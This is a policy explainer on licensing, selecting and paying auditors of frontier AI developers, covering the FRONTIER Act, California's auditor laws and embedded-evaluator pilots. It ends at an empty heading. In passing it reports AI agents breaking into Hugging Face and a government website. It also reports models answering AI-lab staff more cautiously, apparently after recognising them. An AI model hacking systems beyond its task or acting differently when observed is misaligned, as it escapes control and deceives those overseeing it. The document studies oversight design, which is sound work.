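# Licensing and Choosing Auditors for Frontier AI: Who May Audit, Who Picks the Auditor and Who Pays

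## What a frontier AI audit is and what a government must decide about auditors

A frontier AI audit is an outside examination of a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The auditors assess the models, the safeguards around them and the company's conduct, then report their judgment. The practice is a few years old and still mostly voluntary, so companies decide whether to let outsiders in, which outsiders, and how much to show them. Some governments, chiefly in the United States, have begun to require or encourage audits. Any government that does so must decide who may audit, who picks the auditor for a given company, and who pays.

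Lawmakers usually identify frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models, by the computing power used in training, by revenue or by spending. Researchers may use performance instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The paper defines auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, both using deep access to non-public information. Such access is the most demanding condition, since most outside assessments still rely on public documents and publicly available products. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying together as third-party assessment. The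 differences between these activities seldom matter when deciding who should choose and pay the people who do them.

### What an auditor examines

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which name the dangers a company tests for and the safeguards it will put in place. An auditor can check whether the company follows its framework. For example, if a framework promises automatic monitoring of every model that staff use inside the company, the auditor can ask for the logs and look for deployments that ran without a monitor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives gaps in monitoring as an example of risks that depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the first round of assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026 does not include compliance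 checks of this kind.

A company can keep every promise in its framework and still be unsafe if the promises are weak. So an auditor may also judge whether the framework and the company's argument that risk is low are good enough. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the report along with non-public material that Anthropic supplied. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report does not adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) posted the original review and an updated version in May, when it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in the ways the updated version anticipated. This kind of work depends heavily on the auditor's judgment, so anything that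 biases that judgment could affect the result.

Auditors also test models directly. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. They measured its capabilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and probed how well its safeguards held. Test results need careful reading because a model may behave differently for different people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the person they were dealing with. The effects were small on average, but models answered AI lab employees more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes showed in their written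 reasoning that they had recognized the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do this.

How much an audit can establish depends on what the auditor can see, and Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" on that basis. At Level 1, where they placed the best existing practice in January 2026, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. Level 2 requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At Level 4, which like Level 3 is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

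### How audits became a policy question in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that admissions of similar incidents followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

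The breach also changed the debate about evaluators' access. Outside evaluators had often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior, argued in September that no pre-release test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly, and proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies so that others could verify the slowdown. Krywko reports that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Sam Altman pledged the same kind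 of access at OpenAI that day.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month supporting standards for independent evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the signatories want developers to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. They also want each developer to give several groups the same access as its own safety employees. A developer would then benefit less from having one lenient evaluator.

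Then came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence".) It is a single page and voluntary, as the law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), makes plain. Each company undertakes to:

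- run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, above all for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended access to other systems;
- empower an internal team to check that those controls work;
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator;
- give an independent committee of its board oversight of the whole.

The outside auditor's task is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That wording covers whether the controls work, but does not plainly cover whether they are the right ones, which is the sort of question METR took up in its review of Anthropic's risk report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method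 of testing. The signatories are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves, and they acknowledge that the steps might later become law.

Dates for carrying out the Accord came only in December. Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), and members of the task force met the companies on December 3. According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, though a company that misses these dates breaks no law.

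### Who does the work, and on what terms

Small specialist bodies dominate the field in late 2026. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce examine models and the companies behind them, SecureBio specializes in biological risk, and Goodfire analyzes models' internal workings. Larger firms are starting to enter the field. Anthropic is working with the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to cover model evaluations and adversarial testing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs a think tank on AI auditing, said that accounting, assurance and testing firms could enter too (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). He imagines teams drawn from an audit firm, a cybersecurity firm, a safety nonprofit and perhaps a university, since few individuals have all the skills. Government institutes can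 also test models, as the American and British institutes did in 2024.

Auditors negotiate their access with developers. Brundage and colleagues describe custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of audits. Access has gradually deepened. Anthropic sent METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its own risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and a year later evaluators work from desks in developers' offices.

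Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same view of internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and METR's terms are the best it offers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which now includes SecureBio, do narrowly scoped work and need approval to publish.

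OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce and ties the program to OpenAI's commitments under the Accord. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the agreements in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test its models for deception and similar faults. OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce calls this access "not comparable" to an employee's.

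Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that Apollo has a longer stay, with six people inside OpenAI for four months, and the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can propose names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story. It can publish what it learns from those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi likens it to contract work. He welcomes all four engagements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently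 fired agree. They have reason to resent OpenAI, but the published terms support their central point that no outside evaluator there yet has employee-level access.

Some of these contracts involve no fee. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no fee for the OpenAI pilot, and OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

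### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact if nothing biases its judgment, so that it would report the same finding whatever the consequences for itself. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider, looking at its contracts, investments and personal ties, would see no cause for doubt. Outsiders cannot inspect an auditor's state of mind, so rules mostly address appearance, by forbidding shareholdings or side contracts that would give a reasonable person cause for doubt. An auditor can have either kind of independence without the other, so one with no visible conflicts may still soften its findings.

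Anthropic's own test is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of fees largely meets the financial part, but METR still needs developers to invite it back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor bills, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to her that they are cautious because they hope the developer will give them access again. An unpaid auditor can feel that pressure as strongly as a paid one if its work depends on access to frontier models.

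Embedding auditors in a company may also weaken their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned in Krywko's article that auditors with a badge, a desk and a place at Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and that access seems hard to get from a distance.

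Anthropic defends embedding evaluators by comparing it to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company concedes the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic invited METR, whereas a regulator sends bank examiners, and this difference bears directly on independence.

### Three decisions and five designs

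A government that wants audits it can rely on has three choices to make, and it can make them separately.

A government must decide who may audit, who picks the auditor and who pays. It can let anyone offer audits, ask auditors to register their names and details on a public list, or require a license, which it grants after testing an auditor's competence and independence and can revoke. The developer can choose its auditor, or a public body can assign one, by its own judgment or by lottery. The developer can pay the auditor directly, or the fee can come from a common fund, financed by a levy on developers or by the state.

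| Design | Who may audit | Who picks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed company choice | Anyone the developer will admit | The developer | The developer, unless the auditor works unpaid |
| Licensed company choice | License holders | The developer, from the licensed pool | The developer |
| Government assignment, developer pays | License holders or others the state finds eligible | A public body, by judgment or lottery | The developer under audit |
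| Government assignment, pooled funding | License holders or others the state finds eligible | A public body, by judgment or lottery | A common fund |
| Audit by the state | Government staff | The responsible agency | The state, which may recover the cost from developers |

Each option in the table gives the developer less control than the one above it. Licensing keeps out incompetent auditors, but a developer can still choose the license holder that will demand the least, a practice known as evaluator shopping. Assigning auditors to developers prevents this, but if the developer still pays the auditor, the two may haggle over hours and scope. Pooled funding removes that direct payment, but the state must then run a fund and set prices. Audit by the state uses no private auditors, so it depends on whether the government has the expertise. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors partly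 because they do not want to rely on governments alone for technical skill, capacity and speed.

Real arrangements do not always fit one row. Anthropic chose METR to do its work there but paid it no fee. A government could also let the developer pick the auditor and have a pooled fund pay. State audits can also be voluntary. Crowell & Moring note that in June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of frontier models before their public release.

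The Accord belongs in the top row because it requires no license and lets the companies choose their auditors and arrange payment. Lawmakers have begun to move toward the lower rows. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws, one on standards for "independent verification organizations" and one that creates a registry of evaluators. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require auditors to hold a federal license before auditing a developer. A supporter was still seeking a committee vote on it that month.

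## A federal license for auditors: how the FRONTIER Act would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would require the largest AI developers to hire auditors who hold a federal license. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. Congress has not passed it, and Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. The July text would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to license private auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each of the largest developers would then choose a licensed IVO.

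### Two sizes of developer, two kinds of audit

The bill covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company's revenue and its spending on AI development determine how much outside examination it needs. Both figures cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside examination |
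|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit, no license needed |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO |

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Each year, an auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the framework, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. Auditors need demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but no official checks this in advance. The bill bars financial interests between auditor and developer, and fees that depend on the audit's result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer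 must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. METR did this kind of work when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the two jobs to grading. A professor can quickly see that a student has answered the question, but needs much longer to judge the argument.

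The IVO assesses whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model contributed by helping someone develop or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

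Testing alone cannot show whether a developer meets this standard. Two competent IVOs could agree on how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon and still reach opposite conclusions, because one expects the model to contribute more to medicine. A developer would have reason to hire the more optimistic IVO. The bill requires the office to set minimum requirements for assessments in some form, and the Under Secretary could use them to limit such differences.

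King supports the bill but objects to its thresholds. A developer counts as very large only if it passes both a revenue test and a spending test, so a research venture with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion without qualifying. The large category also requires passing two tests, one of them on revenue, so such a venture would not even need a compliance audit. King would require only one of the two tests. He also objects that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better algorithms may let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

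### Getting a license

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue licensing rules, after public comment. An applicant would then submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use to judge a developer;
- how it will prescribe corrective action and assess whether the developer has taken it;
- how it will keep its methods current as models and companies change;
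- any subcontractors it will use;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable risk mitigation. Taken literally, the second test is very demanding, because an auditor can report that safeguards are weak but cannot ensure that the developer strengthens them. Audit methods are also immature, as Brundage and colleagues' ranking of current practice suggests. An Under Secretary who applied the words strictly might license nobody. Since the duty to hire an IVO begins only a year after the first license, the largest developers would then face no IVO assessment.

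The independence requirement also needs interpretation. The rules must make IVOs disclose their funding and revenue, and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. But a developer that retains an IVO will presumably pay it, and the bill doesn't say when an organization that depends on fees from the industry counts as independent of it, so the Under Secretary would have to decide.

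The Under Secretary would decide whether to grant or revoke a license, with advice from expert panels on particular catastrophic risks. A panel on biological weapons, for example, could evaluate methods that few civil servants understand.

An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The IVO remains responsible for the whole report. Subcontracting suits a field of mostly small specialist bodies, and resembles the mixed teams Miles Brundage has in mind. A group such as SecureBio could apparently handle the biological part of an assessment without its own license.

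### From hiring an IVO to an emergency order

Each developer retains a licensed IVO of its own "choice", as King describes it, and no public body has a say in the decision. The bill sets no minimum term for an engagement and does not restrict a developer's freedom to replace its IVO after an unfavorable report, though the Under Secretary's rules might.

Once hired, the IVO can ask for access to any unredacted materials, records, staff and systems that it reasonably needs. A developer that refuses faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information, and the IVO must describe any material limits in its report. These access rights go well beyond the terms of OpenAI's current pilots. The IVO must also consider catastrophic risks from models that the developer uses only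 internally.

The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot hold back a finished report or bargain over its wording before the government sees it. The bill does not prohibit an IVO from showing the developer earlier drafts. The report covers the IVO's methods, any limits on its work, the weaknesses it found and the corrective actions it recommends. The official in charge of the assessment signs the report and certifies that it is accurate and that the IVO has no conflicts of interest.

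Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary that opinion and a summary of the IVO's findings. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. If the attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, they can require the Under Secretary to review it.

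These provisions require the developer to answer the IVO's recommendations but do not expressly require it to carry them out, so a developer could reply that it will change nothing. The IVO would then tell the Under Secretary in its opinion that the response was inadequate, and the published report might embarrass the company. The Under Secretary could tighten the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and might be able to write rules requiring some corrective action. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, welcomes the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early.

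An IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, or that the developer's account of its response is no longer accurate. If it finds that a model's weak safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary may then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, including its development and internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison.

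The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or to check an earlier finding. The Under Secretary can address the demand to the developer or to "a licensed IVO", which seems to allow the use of an IVO the developer didn't choose. An assessment by a different IVO would be a back-check, a second independent examination that tests whether the first auditor reported truthfully. The bill does not require back-checks and has no provision on who would pay for them.

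### How an IVO loses its license

The Under Secretary must revoke a license on finding that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its obligations as an IVO;
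- models it verified fail, or have failed, to reach acceptable risk mitigation.

An IVO can therefore lose its license when a model it verified proves unsafe, even if the IVO was careful and used the best methods available. This can happen without a disaster, because the test is whether the safeguards were adequate. The IVO's only defense is to show that it reported the specific weakness and recommended corrective actions that would have been adequate, and that the failure happened because the developer neglected those actions, not because of any fault in the IVO's own work.

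Revocation is nearly the only sanction an IVO faces under the bill. An IVO may not knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material in a report, but the civil penalties for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers.

### Immunity from lawsuits

If a catastrophic risk materializes, the victims generally cannot sue the IVO that assessed the model if it was licensed at the time. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk that made harm highly probable.

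Few plaintiffs could meet this test. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss. If the IVO had followed the Act and its rules, its conduct would not legally count as willful misconduct. Because the exception covers only physical harm, a company that lost $2 billion of property in an AI-run cyberattack could not recover from the IVO even if the IVO had lied in its report.

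Unlicensed compliance auditors would not get this protection. It is unclear whether subcontractors would, because the bill makes them "stand in the place of" the IVO but grants immunity only to an IVO.

The best argument for immunity is that few auditors would otherwise take the work. A catastrophe could cost far more than a small nonprofit owns, and insurers have little experience from which to price the risk. Liability would also give a small specialist little extra reason to be careful, since losing its license might already put it out of business. A large accounting or testing firm, however, could lose its AI license and carry on with its other work. Such a firm might fear damages more than losing its license, and immunity removes that threat.

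### Do revocation and immunity give a sound incentive?

With lawsuits mostly gone, an IVO's incentive to report honestly depends on how likely the Under Secretary is to discover a bad assessment. Suppose an IVO has three equally valuable clients and finds a serious weakness at one of them. If reporting it carries a 20 percent chance of losing that client, the expected loss from reporting is 0.2 of a client. If the IVO keeps quiet, assume a 5 percent chance that the Under Secretary finds out and revokes its license, which would lose it all three clients. The expected loss is then 0.05 × 3, or 0.15 of a client, so the IVO has a financial incentive to keep quiet.

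If closer supervision raises the chance of discovery to 10 percent, the expected cost of silence doubles to 0.3 and the IVO does better by being honest. The percentages are invented, and real auditors also care about their reputation and preventing harm. But the example shows why revocation is a weaker threat to an IVO with few clients. With one client instead of three, the IVO would still do better by staying silent at a 10 percent chance of discovery. Few companies are large enough to need an IVO, so many IVOs might have only one or two clients.

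The defense for an IVO that gave warning adds a reason to be honest, because a proper warning also protects the license. But it could encourage defensive reports. An IVO could protect itself against most failures by listing every conceivable weakness with a remedy for each, but this would make its important findings harder to spot. Developers would probably avoid hiring such an IVO, which would limit defensive reporting but also hurt auditors who are strict for good reason.

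The incentives are therefore sound only if the Under Secretary regularly checks IVOs' work. The Under Secretary can do this by ordering extra assessments, but regular checks depend largely on staff and money. The July bill authorizes no funds for supervising IVOs, and the fees it lets the Under Secretary charge developers cover only the cost of registering them.

### What changed from the June draft

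Obernolte and Trahan had proposed more money in a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would have put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that succeeded the American AI safety institute, in charge of licensing. It authorized $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. It offered no public money to IVOs, and CAISI could have charged them fees to recover its costs.

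| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing authority | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who must retain an IVO | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| What the IVO judges | Compliance and adequacy | Adequacy |
| Deadline for referring an imminent risk | Seven days | 72 hours |
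| Defense for an IVO that gave warning | None | Yes |
| Money for the licensing authority | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | No authorization for licensing |
| Duration of the IVO rules | Three years | No end date |

The July bill treats IVOs more fairly than the draft did. The draft would have required CAISI to revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO had verified failed, even if the IVO had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored it. The July bill also directs an urgent warning to an official who can stop the model. The draft sent it to the attorney general and participating states to enforce the Act, and gave nobody the power to issue an emergency order.

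But under the higher thresholds, fewer developers would need an IVO, so each IVO would have fewer potential clients and more to lose by offending one. A company with $1 billion in annual revenue, for instance, would have needed an IVO under the draft. Under the July bill, it would need only a compliance audit, and only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

The sponsors also changed how federal law would displace state law. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically target AI model development, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter on June 16 opposing this.

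The July bill is narrower. It bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. But this bar has no end date, so in those three areas it would outlast the draft's bar. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of its targets. States could apparently still license or register auditors, as long as they did not require developers to use them.

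### An industry-funded watchdog

The Trump administration has considered a different approach. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan in July 2026 for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nongovernmental body that brokerage firms fund and that regulates them under the Commission's authority. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet reviewed it. It was unclear how the government would fund the new body or what assessments it would conduct.

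AI companies had reason to want more predictable treatment from the government. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. The FRONTIER Act responds to this concern by letting federal officials restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders.

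Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan that month. He proposes a standards body under federal oversight, with a board of independent technical experts to review models. Industry would pay for the body's staff and computing power. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological dangers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

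One body with a common budget would prevent developers from shopping for an evaluator or paying one directly, but they could still try to influence it. Bessent's plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards, so successful lobbying could weaken the review of every company at once. A single reviewer would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes, whereas IVOs with different methods might notice what others had missed. In September, Trump signed the voluntary Accord instead of adopting Bessent's plan.

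### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports Obernolte's argument that the bill protects Americans from catastrophe while giving developers clear rules. King and Fathom are more interested in its flexibility. The bill sets an objective and lets IVOs develop competing methods and revise them as models change, without waiting for Congress.

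King expects the work to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes. He argues that developers will avoid an IVO known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. They probably will, but they may also want a favorable assessment. King relies on the threat of revocation to keep IVOs rigorous, so his argument, too, depends on the Commerce Department supervising them closely.

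The July bill won over some critics of the June draft. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written", described the July bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, called it "meaningfully better".

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. The bill requires IVOs and very large developers to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but it creates no general duty for developers to record safety decisions as they make them. An IVO might therefore have to reconstruct a decision months later from whatever the company happened to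 keep.

The division of power between the states and the federal government remains the most contested subject. At a panel in Washington on December 1, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia attacked a three-year ban on state rules, which he attributed to the FRONTIER Act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The three-year limit comes from the June draft, but his objection applies more strongly to a ban with no end date. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, wanted a consistent national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought Congress should match the strongest state protections.

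Trahan has moved toward Butler's position. On November 19 she released an outline under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would then have to decide whether a given state law is more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. That may be hard if, for example, a state accepts unlicensed auditors but gives them more access.

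*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. It would add audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their successors largely without people. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The July bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of September 9. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

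Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless H.R. 9925 passes before early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will hold only 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there. Trump could also veto whatever passes. The bill would therefore probably still need Republican votes, and Trahan could lose more than one of them if Obernolte stopped supporting it.

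## State laws: registration, voluntary approval and pilots

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress, and California and Illinois have gone furthest. California has laws on who may audit AI companies but does not require any company to be audited. Illinois will require frontier developers to have an audit every year but does not license or register auditors.

### California's compulsory register

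Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on September 9, 2026. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to register. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets auditors apply for a state credential as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Both laws apply to AI in general, so they also cover auditors who never work with frontier models.

From January 1, 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Because the rule applies to anyone who conducts a covered audit, it includes auditors who work for free, as METR does.

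That definition probably covers an audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework, which California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and comply with. It may not cover an audit that measures what a model can do or judges whether the framework is strict enough. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 had a wider definition that included assessments under an "advanced safety standard". Legislators later dropped that wording, so some of the hardest work on frontier models may need no registration.

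To register, an auditor must give the agency:

- its business name and contact details;
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

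The auditor also pays an annual fee, which cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency publishes the filing beside a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. It also issues a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertising.

Registration does not test competence. The law requires no examination or minimum experience, and gives the agency no express ground for refusing an applicant who files the documents and pays. A firm that has never tested a frontier model could register if it wrote down a procedure. The published procedures may still help a developer or journalist compare auditors, but auditors can redact trade secrets, which may include the details readers most need.

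AB 1405 does regulate auditors' work after they register. An audit team must collectively have the knowledge and skills the audit requires, and it must follow widely recognized industry standards where appropriate ones exist. Few such standards exist for frontier AI. The only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is the voluntary one that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The state agency that runs the register may adopt further professional standards on competence and independence, and demanding standards could make the register work more like a license.

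### Audit reports and complaints

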